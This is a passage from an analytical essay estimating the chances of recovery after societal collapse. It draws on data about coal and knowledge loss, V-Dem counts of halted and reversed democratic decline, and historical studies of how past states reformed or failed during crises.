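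### Fuel, knowledge and people

British iron production grew from about 2,500 tonnes a year in the 1700s to 2.5 million by 1850. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* says this scale would have been impossible without coal. In an essay that a blog reposted as *Your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, argues that early steam engines wasted so much fuel that people without easily mined coal might never have the chance to test and improve them.

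The economic historian Gregory Clark argues in *Coal Is the Wrong Materialism* (Cato Unbound, 2010) that coal shaped the later Industrial Revolution but did not create it. The coalfields of north-east England were as close to Amsterdam as to London, and the Dutch could have bought the same coal, yet they did not industrialise first. This is good evidence that coal was not enough to start an industrial revolution, but it does not show that an industrial revolution could reach the scale of 1850 without coal.

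Rodriguez thought there was enough coal left for at least one more attempt. In 2018 a single surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal wherever trees grow well. She was much less sure there would be enough resources after many collapses.

*A quick review of resource depletion* reports a similar disagreement between two philosophers. Ord found no evidence that shortages of fossil fuels, metals or phosphorus threaten humanity's long-term potential, while William MacAskill thinks easily accessible fossil fuels may be crucial to recovery. Both could be right, because a society that already has solar panels and reactors needs coal less than one that has not invented them yet.

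Metals may be easier to get than they were the first time, since survivors could melt down already-refined scrap. They could also salvage tools. The first precise metal screw thread took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, but anyone who found one could use it to cut more.

Ruins alone do not guarantee that people will relearn a skill. Rodriguez notes that builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete and did not recover it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. She has more faith in books. Of the world's 2.6 million libraries, about 700,000 are in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. But survivors may struggle to learn practical skills, such as surgery, from books. Blanco and colleagues add that later generations may not understand the stores of knowledge left for them, or even know that these stores exist.

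Small populations can also lose skills they already have. Rodriguez explains this with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *Tasmanian effect*, in which most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher and a skill survives because a few become better. If one pupil in a hundred surpasses the teacher, a village with ten pupils has only about a 10 per cent chance of producing such a pupil, while a city with a thousand is almost certain to. Poor harvests can make the problem worse by keeping the population small, which leaves fewer people to invent better methods, and hungry farmers cannot risk their crops on an experiment.

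Survivors might also reject the technology that caused the disaster. Rodriguez doubted that this would stop recovery for long, because every group would have to keep rejecting it for centuries, even though any group that adopted it would benefit.

### What a recovery may leave out

A society can regain its population or its factories without regaining everything else it lost. By 1824 Europe had far more people than in Roman times, but its builders were only then recovering a building material the Romans had used. Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone assessing a recovery must specify which functions matter and how fully they must be restored. A society could recover without recreating today's institutions, and it might recover while its people remain permanently disempowered.

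A civilisation that recovers from collapse may still have worse prospects than ours. With one set of rough inputs, Arepo's simpler calculator gives humanity a 52 per cent chance of lasting security today, but only a 28 per cent chance for a later civilisation that has recovered to a time of perils.

A recovered civilisation's values are harder to include in these calculations. Arepo's calculators count any interstellar civilisation as a success, even a tyranny, because Arepo left welfare out of the project. Rodriguez pointed out that cultures and institutions often last for centuries, and hoped this would help survivors rebuild. But oppressive institutions can last just as long, and a collapse might bring them to power.

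In the formula, r should therefore be the chance of regaining a position as promising as the one people lost, which may be much lower than the chance of rebuilding industry. Suppose survivors rebuild industry nine times in ten, but a third of those recoveries end in a permanent tyranny. Then r is 0.6 instead of 0.9, and with s = 0.5 the chance of reaching a secure future worth having falls from about 91 to 71 per cent.

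## How often has democratic decline been stopped at each stage?

Democracies have declined often enough for researchers to count how often they recovered, whereas there has never been a worldwide collapse to learn from. Since 1900, dozens of countries have gone through autocratization, a substantial and sustained decline in their democratic institutions. Political scientists can date when each decline began and when democracy broke down or returned. Because they have also recorded the declines that people stopped, their data can be used to estimate pass probabilities, unlike Turner's accident reports.

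Most of the counts come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its country experts rate elections, free speech, the freedom to organise and other features of political life. V-Dem combines these ratings into an Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1.

### How researchers date a decline

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) divides democratic survival into two stages. A democracy may avoid decline, or it may begin to decline but stop before it becomes an autocracy.

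The study dates a decline from the first year in which the index falls by at least 0.01, and counts it as an episode of autocratization only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode ends when the index goes five years without another fall, rises by 0.03 in one year, or rises by 0.10 over five years. The study counts democracy as broken down if the country becomes a closed autocracy, which has no multiparty elections for its government, or an electoral autocracy, whose multiparty elections are not free and fair enough. An electoral autocracy counts only if it then holds an election or stays that way for five years.

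People can identify the start of a democratic decline, like the start of Turner's incubation period, only in retrospect. Suppose a democracy scores 0.70 and loses 0.02 a year. In the second year, nobody could tell the decline from an ordinary fluctuation. After five years the democracy has lost 0.10, and researchers date the episode from the first year. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's latest annual report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), identified an episode in Cambodia for the first time and dated its start to 2015.

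### From the first decline to breakdown

Between 1900 and 2019 there were 4,374 country-years (one country observed for one year) in which a democracy was not already in decline. A decline began in 96 of them, or 2.2 per cent. If this small risk stayed the same every year, a democracy would have about a 51 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without a decline. That is close to what happened between 1994 and 2023, when 54 per cent of democracies had no decline, according to the V-Dem policy brief *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience* (Nord and Lindberg, 2025).

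Of the 96 episodes, 59 began after 1992, partly because there were more democracies by then. But the share of democracies that avoided a decline in a given year also fell, from about 98 to 97 per cent.

By the end of 2019, 84 of the 96 episodes of democratic decline had finished, and only 19 of those (23 per cent) had ended without a breakdown. *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, gave the share as 20 per cent because it divided the 19 by all 96 episodes, including the 12 whose outcome was still unknown.

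The V-Dem brief gives an even lower figure. It counts 99 episodes in democracies from 1900 to 2023, of which 84 had finished. Nine of those 84, or 11 per cent, ended without a breakdown. From 1994 to 2023 it was eight out of 49, or 16 per cent. The other study found 19 successes in mostly the same history. V-Dem recalculates its scores for all past years when it updates the data, so some countries that had narrowly avoided breakdown may now be counted as having broken down. The pass probability of this stage is therefore between 0.77 and 0.89, depending on the version of the data.

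### What protects a democracy at each stage

It is harder to work out what helps a declining democracy survive, because countries in decline are not typical democracies. If wealth protects countries from decline, a rich democracy that declines anyway probably has some other serious weakness, such as a governing party that controls most of the press. If researchers compared only countries already in decline, such weaknesses could make wealth seem to offer no protection.

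Boese and colleagues handled this with a *Heckman selection model*, which links two equations. The first uses 3,759 country-years to estimate the probability that a democracy is in decline in a given year. The second uses the 330 country-years in which a decline was under way to estimate the probability that democracy breaks down, and corrects for how those countries entered the sample.

To make the correction, the researchers needed factors that affect whether a country declines but not how the decline ends. They chose the country's number of earlier declines, its region, and the shares of countries worldwide that were becoming more democratic and less democratic. This choice is debatable, since a worldwide swing towards autocracy might also make breakdown more likely. But they got similar results for the second stage without the correction.

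The table combines the findings of the 2020 and 2021 versions.

| Factor | Linked to avoiding decline? | Linked to averting breakdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Courts that can restrain the government | Yes | Yes |
| A legislature that can restrain the government | Yes | No clear link |
| Higher income per person | Yes | No clear link |
| Economic growth | No clear link | No clear link |
| More democratic neighbours | No clear link | Yes |
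| Longer experience of democracy | Yes in 2021, unclear in 2020 | Yes |

Very rich democracies almost never begin to decline, but there is no sign that wealth stops the decline once it begins. Hungary was a liberal democracy in the European Union when Viktor Orbán's party took power in 2010. V-Dem has classified it as an electoral autocracy since 2018.

Boese and colleagues suggest that legislatures may lose their power early in a decline, which leaves the courts as the last line of defence. Recent events in the United States fit this pattern. Nord and colleagues report that V-Dem's score for how well Congress restrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

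These findings are correlations, and those for the second stage are based on fewer than 100 episodes, so a moderate effect of wealth could easily go undetected. They are still a good reason not to assume that whatever prevents a decline from starting will also stop one already under way.

### Recovery after breakdown

Many countries have recovered after democracy broke down. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counted how often autocratization was followed by renewed democratization that began within five years of its end. This happened in 48 per cent of finished episodes from 1900 to 2022 (98 of 204). The share was 42 per cent (66 of 158) before the mid-1990s and has been 70 per cent (32 of 46) since then. Nord (2025) updated the overall figure to 52 per cent (102 of 198) for 1900 to 2023.

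These figures include autocracies that became harsher and then relaxed, so they don't show how often democracies recover. Only 44 of the 98 turnarounds began in democracies. In 39 of those, democracy broke down first, and nearly all of these countries became democracies again.

The V-Dem brief covers only declines that began in democracies. It finds that 46 per cent of declines from 1900 to 2023 ended in a U-turn, its term for a recovery that follows a breakdown. From 1994 to 2023, U-turns followed 54 per cent of breakdowns.

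According to the brief's figures, about 16 of every 100 democracies that went into decline after 1993 stopped before breakdown. Of the 84 that broke down, 45 soon began to recover and 39 did not. Declining democracies were therefore more likely to begin recovering soon after a breakdown, as about half did, than to prevent one.

This is surprising if each failure weakens a country's capacity to respond. The figures combine coups with gradual declines, which may partly explain this. A coup can end democracy overnight, but if the soldiers soon hand back power, the old courts and parties may still be there to take over. Nord and colleagues expect recovery to take longer when a government has gradually dismantled its institutions or turned them to its own use.

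An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 50 democracies suffer coups and another 50 decline gradually. All 50 coups end democracy, and 35 of those countries recover. Of the gradual declines, 30 end in breakdown, and only five of those countries recover. The overall recovery rate after breakdown is then one in two (40 of 80), but the rate after gradual breakdown is one in six (5 of 30).

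### Do the recoveries last?

A country can complete a U-turn and then lose its democracy again. Argentina completed three U-turns between 1950 and 1974, but a coup in 1976 brought in the most repressive dictatorship in its history.

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, checked whether countries that had returned to democracy kept the level they had regained. They counted a recovery as lasting if the Electoral Democracy Index fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. By their figures, about 82 per cent of recoveries before 1994 lasted, but almost 90 per cent of those since then did not. The only exceptions in the later group were Mali and Malawi, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

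The article lists 21 recoveries since 1994, but according to a note, five of them ended in 2022, the last year of the data, too recently to assess. Excluding them leaves two successes out of 16, or 12.5 per cent. Other recent recoveries also had less than five years of data, and can fairly be counted as failures only if they had already slipped. No whole number out of the 19 earlier recoveries in the text gives the article's figure of 82 per cent, but a small error there would not remove the large difference between earlier and later recoveries.

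The test is also strict. A recovery can fail it with a fall of just over 0.05, about half of what V-Dem requires for an episode of autocratization, even if the country remains a democracy.

The later history of some well-known successes supports the article's main point. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* lists eight countries that V-Dem researchers had cited as examples of U-turns: Bolivia, Ecuador, the Maldives, Moldova, North Macedonia, Slovenia, South Korea and Zambia. By the end of 2025, according to Nord and colleagues, Moldova and Slovenia were declining again, Zambia was an autocracy again, and Ecuador and the Maldives had become less democratic. South Korea had begun a second decline, but it withstood its president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024 and was a liberal democracy in 2025.

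Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why recoveries fail. First, the old government's appointees and laws remain. In Poland, the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but the constitutional court it had filled with loyalists kept obstructing the next government's reforms, and a president allied to the party could veto them. Second, new leaders have reasons to keep the powers they inherit. Hakainde Hichilema won Zambia's presidency in 2021 on a promise of democratic government, but his government later stopped opposition parties from organising. Third, there is less foreign pressure and money for democracy than in the 1990s.

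### Why the counts disagree

*Alarm or Caution* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) covers only *backsliding*, the gradual erosion of democracy under elected governments. It identifies 25 countries where this had happened since 1990. Four had fully recovered, six had recently begun to recover, six had begun to recover and then declined again, and nine were still declining. Of the four full recoveries, only Sri Lanka's had lasted five years. Those of Czechia, Guatemala and Poland were too recent to judge.

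| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How democracies prevail* | 84 finished declines in democracies, 1900–2019 | The decline ends before breakdown | 19 (23%) |
| V-Dem brief | 84 finished declines in democracies, 1900–2023 | The decline ends before breakdown | 9 (11%) |
| V-Dem brief | Breakdowns, 1994–2023 | A U-turn follows | 54% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 16 returns to democracy since 1994 that could be assessed | The regained level holds for five years | 2 (12.5%) |
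| Somer and McCoy | 25 countries with gradual declines since 1990 | The country regains its original score | 4 (16%), one of them for five years |

Most of these results are compatible, because U-turns can be common even if few recoveries last. If about half of breakdowns lead to a U-turn and about an eighth of those recoveries last five years, then about 7 per cent of breakdowns lead to a lasting recovery.

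Somer and McCoy's count is lower than V-Dem's for several reasons. They leave out coups by counting only declines that last at least five years and stay below a set speed. They use V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which also covers the rule of law and checks on the government. They also require a country to regain its full original score, whereas Nord and colleagues' 2024 study treated a country as restored if it came within 0.10 of that score. Individual cases remain open to dispute, such as Poland, which Somer and McCoy count as fully recovered but the 2026 V-Dem report places below its 2015 level.

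The share of countries that are democracies can stay high if new democracies replace the ones that fail, so it shows little about whether a democracy in decline will survive. Kaufman (2025) cites Treisman's finding that this share is close to its highest ever, although the share of liberal democracies has fallen from 24 to 19 per cent since 2010. Kaufman agrees that the outright loss of democracies is far from catastrophic, but notes that such figures omit the many countries that have declined without becoming autocracies.

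### The position at the end of 2025

Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025, down from a record 50 in 2021. Only 18 were becoming more democratic. The drop from 50 to 44 is weak evidence of improvement, because a country also leaves the count when an autocrat succeeds, as happened in Russia and Türkiye.

Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of these, or 54 per cent, had already broken down. This is lower than the historical rate of about 80 per cent, but these episodes are unfinished. V-Dem first identified eight of the 13 surviving cases in its last two reports.

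One of them is the United States, whose score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. The score fell by 0.18 in 2025 alone, more than twice the yearly limit in Somer and McCoy's definition of backsliding, so the decline may have been too fast to qualify.

Ten countries were in the middle of a U-turn, which the 2026 report defines to include recoveries that begin before breakdown. Of the nine that had started as democracies, five (Botswana, Brazil, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland) turned back before democracy broke down, three (Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia) restored it afterwards, and Benin had not restored it. In the 2024 study, only five out of 44 turned back before breakdown, so countries may be getting better at stopping a decline early. But the numbers are small, and it is too early to know which of these recoveries will last. Guatemala and Lesotho had regained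 their earlier level of democracy, while Zambia had already slipped back into autocracy, though it still counted as a U-turn under V-Dem's rules.

### When to act

The V-Dem brief recommends acting within one electoral cycle. In successful recoveries since 1900, countries halted the decline after about four years on average and reversed it after about six. No democracy had regained its old level after declining for more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

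These averages are weaker evidence for acting early than they seem, because they cover only successes. They cannot show whether a country has a better chance of recovery in its third year of decline than in its eighth. To find out, researchers would need to know how many countries were still declining in each year and how many of those then recovered. Quick recoveries may also be common after coups, or in countries whose opposition was strong from the start. Poland had been declining for eight years when its opposition won the 2023 election, so recovery can still be possible after more than one electoral cycle.

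The way institutions weaken provides better evidence. A legislature that can restrain the government is linked to avoiding decline but not to averting breakdown, so people who wait may lose one means of stopping it. Damage also tends to be quicker than repair. In the 2024 study's average turnaround, the decline lasted 2.9 years and the recovery took another 6.1 years, including 2.4 years at the lowest point.

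Early action is also difficult because people disagree about whether there is a threat. In 2010 the Turkish government put 26 constitutional amendments to a single vote. Most were uncontroversial improvements, but a few made it easier to fill the courts with loyalists. Somer and McCoy describe how supporters of democracy split over the package, and many voted for it under the motto "Insufficient but Yes".

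Overreacting can do just as much harm. In Venezuela, opponents of Hugo Chávez tried a coup and a general strike in 2002 and 2003. After these failed, they boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, which helped his party take complete control of the legislature and the supreme court. The V-Dem brief cites research showing that attempts to remove such a leader by irregular means are the most likely to end in breakdown. It is therefore safer to begin with steps that do little harm if the alarm proves false, such as protecting the independence of courts and election authorities. In 2024 Germany wrote the structure of its constitutional court into the constitution, so changing it now takes a two-thirds majority in parliament.

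Many countries have regained democracy after losing it, so late recovery is worth attempting. But after winning an election, a new government still has to deal with the officials and laws its predecessor left behind. Loyalists of the old government can block reforms for years if the new government follows the rules, but breaking the rules to remove them quickly weakens the legal order it is trying to restore.

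### How much would apply to a global collapse?

Many of these countries recovered with outside help. The number of countries in a turnaround rose from one in 1928 to 13 in 1944, and many of these were European countries that Nazi Germany or its allies had occupied. Denmark and the Netherlands count as U-turns, but foreign armies had to defeat the occupier first. Their recovery is good evidence that a society can restore its institutions once someone has removed the threat, but no evidence that it could have removed the threat alone.

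Outside help also matters in less dramatic cases. Countries with democratic neighbours are more likely to avert breakdown. By 2015, foreign governments and international organisations were spending more than $10 billion a year on support for democracy, according to an estimate that Bianchi and colleagues cite. According to the V-Dem brief, such support works only where strong domestic groups can use it.

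In a global collapse there would be no unaffected countries to send armies, money or election observers. In past democratic declines, even countries that received no direct help had a working world economy around them, and most still had functioning hospitals, schools and tax offices. The recovery rate of about one half is therefore a poor estimate of r, the chance of recovering from a collapse of civilisation, and probably too high. The same problem would arise if autocracy spread to every country, because each would lose its democratic neighbours when it needed them.

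Other findings depend less on outside help. What prevents the first stage of a decline may not stop the second, and a restored institution can fail again within a few years. Survivors of a global collapse would have at least as much reason to expect both problems, and they would have no outside help if their first attempt at rebuilding failed.

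## How did past societies get out of mounting crises?

Many democracies that recovered had help from abroad. To find out whether a society can stop a worsening crisis from within, researchers have studied earlier city-states, kingdoms and empires, from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century. In a few of them, the rich and powerful gave up some of their privileges before unrest could turn into civil war or revolution.

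### How the pressure builds

*Structural-demographic theory* explains political instability by changes in the fortunes of ordinary people, the elite and the state. Jack Goldstone, a sociologist, developed it to explain why early modern states such as England, France and China broke down. Peter Turchin, who founded a field of mathematical history called cliodynamics, later turned it into a dynamic model. In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) divide the typical course of events into five stages:

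1. **Growth.** The economy and the population expand, the state can pay its way, and the gap between rich and poor is fairly narrow.
2. **Falling popular well-being.** Growth slows, but the population keeps rising. More people compete for land and work, so wages fall. Landowners and employers profit from the cheap labour, and later writers may remember the period as a golden age.
3. **Competition within the elite.** More people become rich or educated enough to expect high office, but the number of offices hardly changes.
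4. **Weakening state finances.** The elite secures low taxes and hereditary privileges. The state runs short of money to relieve poverty or keep order, and people lose faith in it.
5. **Crisis.** An assassination, a riot or a famine sets off major unrest. This may end in civil war, conquest or, more rarely, reform.

Competition within the elite can worsen quickly. Suppose a kingdom has 100 high offices and 120 people who expect one. If the number of candidates doubles but no offices are added, the number of disappointed people rises from 20 to 140. Goldstone thought such people were essential to a revolution, because even a large and angry majority rarely overthrows a government unless part of the elite also turns against it.

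Researchers track these pressures using surviving records, such as wages, the heights of army recruits, university enrolments and public debt. They can combine the results in a *Political Stress Indicator*, where a high score means that serious unrest is likely. Turchin used the theory in 2010 to forecast instability in the following decade, but it does not predict how severe the unrest will be or how it will end.

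*The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, which Turchin co-wrote, counts detailed studies of at least twenty crises and concludes that the data support the theory well. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviews 127 works in the field, about a third of them by Turchin and his co-authors, and finds that researchers have applied the theory more often than they have tested it. Like the Pueblo study of warning signs, a study that works backward from a revolution cannot count false alarms.

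### What 168 crises led to

The theory's supporters have also collected data on how crises end. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) presents the Crisis Database, part of Seshat, a large databank on past societies. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (Jehn, 2024) describes how the researchers built it. They defined a crisis as a period when unrest or institutional failure seemed to be increasing compared with the previous 50 years or so. They gathered 250 cases from historians and the published literature, including some that never became disasters, and kept the 168 with enough information.

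Each crisis has a severity score, which counts how many of 15 consequences occurred, such as civil war, population decline, the assassination of a ruler or conquest by another state. Six further items cover reforms, such as wider voting rights or new public services.

Jehn reports these results from the preprint:

- The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some were over within a year and others lasted more than two centuries.
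- About half of the crises involved a civil war.
- About 5 per cent, or roughly eight cases, ended in some kind of collapse.
- Most crises led to no reform, and severe crises led to no more reform than mild ones.

The last result fits what Nohrstedt and colleagues found for natural hazards. More damage does not reliably lead to more learning.

Hoyer, Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no typical crisis. The French Wars of Religion in the late sixteenth century combined civil wars, massacres, famine, disease and the murder of a king, and more than three million people died. But when the Inca ruling families fought over the succession in the late fifteenth century, life changed little for most other people. According to the abstract of the 2024 preprint, a society's size, religion and period were poor predictors of a crisis's consequences. The slight patterns that Jehn reports, such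 as somewhat milder crises where most people followed a world religion, therefore deserve little weight.

Other summaries make the record sound worse. In a 2026 policy brief, Hoyer, Francois and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of crises led to massive loss of life, institutional failure, civil war or even complete collapse. That can be true only because the list of outcomes is so broad, since on Jehn's figures about 95 per cent of the crises did not end in collapse.

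Jehn also reports that reform followed 65 per cent of the crises with a revolution, but only 23 per cent of those without one. He infers that the best way to get reform may be a revolution that people can keep under control. The comparison is too weak to support this, because the database defines a revolution as an attempt to create new political institutions by force. A successful revolution will therefore often produce a new constitution, which counts as a reform. The 23 per cent is more informative, because it suggests that governments have often reformed without a revolution.

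All these percentages depend on how the researchers treated gaps in the evidence. Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, the online version of the data, contains 169 cases. In seven of the first nine, all six reform items are coded "suspected unknown". For the fall of Tiwanaku, an Andean state that broke up between about 1000 and 1150, 15 of the 21 items have this code, including whether there was a civil war. These nine are mostly societies known through archaeology, so later periods probably have fewer gaps. But *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the database, includes in its mildest group cases for which the surviving sources mention no consequences, so some crises may look mild because nobody wrote down what happened.

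A mistake of this kind undid one prominent result from Seshat. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos describe a 2019 study in *Nature*, which reported that complex societies arose before belief in moralising gods. The researchers had counted missing evidence as evidence that a society had no such gods. When critics used only the observed data, the result reversed, and the study was retracted in 2021.

Seshat's defenders can reply that it publishes its codes and marks many uncertain ones, so outsiders can check them. Researchers could also show how much the missing data matter. Suppose 40 of the 168 crises led to reform, 80 did not, and the outcomes of the other 48 are unknown. The reform rate is 33 per cent among the known cases, but it could be anywhere from 24 to 52 per cent across all 168.

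### Three societies that changed course

*Crises Averted* examines four cases from the larger sample in which people had already rioted or fought but no greater disaster followed. In three of them, Rome, England and the United States, the calm lasted for several generations.

In early republican Rome, a closed group of families, the patricians, held the high offices and much of the best land. The other citizens, the plebeians, often had to borrow seed and livestock from the patricians to keep their farms going while they served in the army. If they could not repay, a creditor could take them into bondage. According to tradition, a large group of plebeians occupied a hill outside the city in protest in 494 BCE. Rome was at war in almost every decade and needed them as soldiers, so the patricians had to choose between sharing power and risking defeat.

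Over the next two centuries, they gradually made concessions. The plebeians gained their own officials, the tribunes, as well as land, debt relief and an end to debt bondage. In 287 BCE, their assembly won the power to make law. There was no major popular revolt for more than a century. But rich Romans took over much of the conquered land meant for small farmers, and the old disputes came back. In 133 BCE, senators murdered Tiberius Gracchus, a tribune who wanted to redistribute land. A century of intermittent civil war followed, ending the Republic.

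England in the early nineteenth century had crowded industrial cities, low wages and a growing number of ambitious graduates, but it avoided revolution as Parliament made slow, partial reforms. In 1819, troops attacked a crowd demanding the vote at Peterloo in Manchester, killing several people. In 1832, rather than rely on force alone, Parliament gave the vote to smaller landowners and some townspeople. In 1838, the Chartist movement published the People's Charter, which demanded the vote for all men. Parliament rejected the movement's petitions, but over the following decades it passed laws to improve working conditions, and in 1867 it extended the vote to many urban working men. Women did not gain the vote on the same terms as men until 1928.

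Judgements about what counts as a reform can matter a lot. Hoyer and colleagues include the Poor Law of 1834, which they describe as an attempt to increase support for people who could not work. But the law is better known for making relief harsher by sending the poor to workhouses, and it provoked some of the protests that led to the Charter.

The United States had already failed to prevent one disaster, the Civil War. The war ended slavery, but rapid industrialisation afterwards brought extreme inequality and dangerous working conditions, and strikes and riots spread from the 1870s. In 1902, President Theodore Roosevelt mediated in a coal strike, and the banker J. P. Morgan encouraged a compromise. Other employers changed their minds later. John D. Rockefeller Jr, a part-owner of mines in Colorado, began to support elected workers' representatives after striking miners fought state forces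 there in 1913 and 1914.

The US Congress gave injured railway workers a route to compensation in 1908, introduced an income tax shortly before World War I, and protected the right to form unions in 1935. Unrest fell sharply after the war and stayed low until inequality began to grow again in the 1970s. The war probably helped by uniting the country, but wages had begun to rise relative to the economy before the United States joined it. Some of the relief came from excluding other people. Congress restricted immigration in 1924, which reduced competition for jobs, and leading universities limited admissions largely on class and ethnic grounds.

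### Did Russia avert its crisis or postpone it?

The fourth case is Russia under Emperor Alexander II. Most Russians were peasants, and many were serfs, bound to a landowner's estate and burdened with rents, taxes and compulsory labour. The state had lost the Crimean War by 1856 and was deep in debt. Despite opposition from much of the nobility, Alexander freed the serfs in 1861 and then reformed the courts and schools.

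To get the nobles to agree to emancipation, Alexander II made the former serfs pay for their land. The total they owed to landowners and the state hardly changed, and many had less or worse land than before. The nobles also lost out, and the number of estates they owned fell by 11,000, or 8.4 per cent, between 1862 and 1877. Peasant revolts died down during the 1860s, but a populist group assassinated Alexander in 1881, and revolution brought down the monarchy in 1917.

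Hoyer and colleagues concede that Russia arguably only delayed its crisis. They judge success over one or two generations, and the 1917 revolution came 56 years after the serfs were freed, so Russia is at best a borderline success even by that standard. A better test is whether the reforms reduced the pressures behind the unrest. In the United States, ordinary people's living standards rose for decades, and the government kept adding to its early reforms. In Russia, the peasants remained poor, the nobles grew more hostile, and the state lacked the money to do more. The monarchy might have survived without the severe shock of World War I, but tension had been rising again since the late nineteenth century, so it is more accurate to say that Russia postponed its crisis than that it ended it.

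Postponing a crisis still helps if people use the extra time. England's 1832 reform left most workers without a vote, and if Parliament had stopped there, historians might now call it a delay too.

### How often would reform work?

Hoyer and colleagues think reform succeeded when enough of the elite supported it, when it dealt with several grievances at once, and when the state could afford to keep it going. They contrast this with China's Qing dynasty, which increased the number of disappointed candidates by letting more people pass its civil service examination without creating more jobs for them. The policy brief also cites fourteenth-century Egypt, where the Mamluk rulers spent heavily on monuments to themselves as floods and plague killed their subjects. It says the state collapsed soon after the civil war that followed, but the Mamluks ruled until 1517.

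The four societies also had advantages that had little to do with their leaders' foresight. All four had recently conquered new territory, which brought in resources. Rome and England could send people to colonies, and the threat of war gave the elite a reason to keep soldiers and taxpayers loyal. These advantages do not fully explain the outcomes, since Ireland had a higher emigration rate than England but more political violence, and France and Spain had revolutions despite having colonies. Even so, a crisis that affected the whole world would leave nowhere to send people and no foreign enemy to unite against.

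The four societies may also have been under less pressure than those that fell apart. State finances were reasonably sound in England and the United States, and apparently in Rome, although few Roman records survive. Only Russia clearly had serious financial trouble, and its reforms achieved the least. Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured whether overall pressure was lower in these four cases.

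They argue that elites should reform early, in the second stage or at the start of the third, while the state still has money and the elite is fairly united. Unfortunately, this is also when the elite profits most from the existing system. The advice is plausible, but these cases offer limited support for it. By the study's own account, Rome moved back and forth between the fourth and fifth stages for two centuries and still reformed.

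A more basic objection is that the researchers chose the cases because they had turned out well. They did so deliberately, to find ideas that others could test on a larger sample, which is a reasonable way to begin. One genuine success is enough to show that a correction is possible even after people have begun to riot, but nobody has counted the failed attempts, so the odds of success are unknown. If four societies escaped disaster through broad reforms, the success rate would be 80 per cent if five in similar trouble had tried them, but only 5 per cent if 80 had.

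Some successes are probably missing too, because crises that are corrected early are less likely to appear in the records. In the eighth century, ruling families with different religions competed for power in the Medang kingdom of Indonesia. They could easily have started a civil war, but the conflict stayed largely peaceful, and many historians do not regard it as a crisis.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

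Researchers have had more success estimating how a state's risk of ending changes with its age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used *survival analysis*, which doctors use to study deaths and engineers use to study mechanical failures. The data covered 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The method estimates the risk of ending soon among states that have already reached a given age, so the risk at age 150, like a pass probability, excludes every state that ended earlier.

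A state's risk of collapse rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last for millennia. In humans, by contrast, the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much beyond 100. According to Washington State University, the pattern for states was similar in Europe, the Americas and China, although Chinese dynasties rarely lasted more than about 300 years.

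Fragile states tend to end early, which lowers the average risk among the sturdier ones that remain, even if no state becomes any safer. This could help explain why the risk levels off, but it cannot explain why it rises before that.

Part of the rise could come from gaps in the record. States that failed within a few years may have left no trace, which would make young states look safer than they were. Such gaps are less likely to explain a rise that continues for two centuries. Possible causes include environmental damage and growing inequality, but the age pattern alone cannot show which matters. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, who co-wrote the study, argues that droughts and other outside shocks are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on the condition of the society they hit. Another co-author, quoted by the University of Exeter, notes that some societies survived their crises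 and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves.

The end of a state is not the same as the collapse of a society. Hartley (2024), in *State Crisis Theory*, distinguishes four outcomes of a state crisis:

- *reform*, a fairly peaceful change in how the state or society works
- *entrenchment*, in which the elite strengthens its hold and resists change
- *breakdown*, a long and violent conflict
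- *collapse*, in which the population falls sharply, the state stops functioning, and people may even lose parts of their culture

A state can end without a social collapse because a state is only the organisation that governs people in a territory. China's Western Han dynasty ended in the year 9, when the regent Wang Mang took the throne, but the Crisis Database records no fall in population and no civil war in that crisis. In Mexico's Oaxaca Valley, the state ruled from Monte Albán broke up around the year 900 into about 15 to 20 smaller ones. The city was largely abandoned, but the valley's population later reached its highest level yet. In the Classic Maya collapse, by contrast, the population of the Copán Valley alone fell from about 28,000 to 15,000 within roughly a century. The survival analysis therefore cannot be used to estimate the risk of a social collapse. It also cannot show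 whether people were better off when a state survived, because a state can survive through entrenchment.

Some scholars doubt that anyone can find general laws in such different histories. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos cite the historian Olivier Hekster, who argues that coincidence limits the search for regularities, and the Egyptologist John Baines, who warns that comparisons can hide important local details. Turchin replies that large groups can behave in regular ways even if their individual members are unpredictable. Physicists, for example, can predict how a gas will behave without being able to predict the path of any single molecule.

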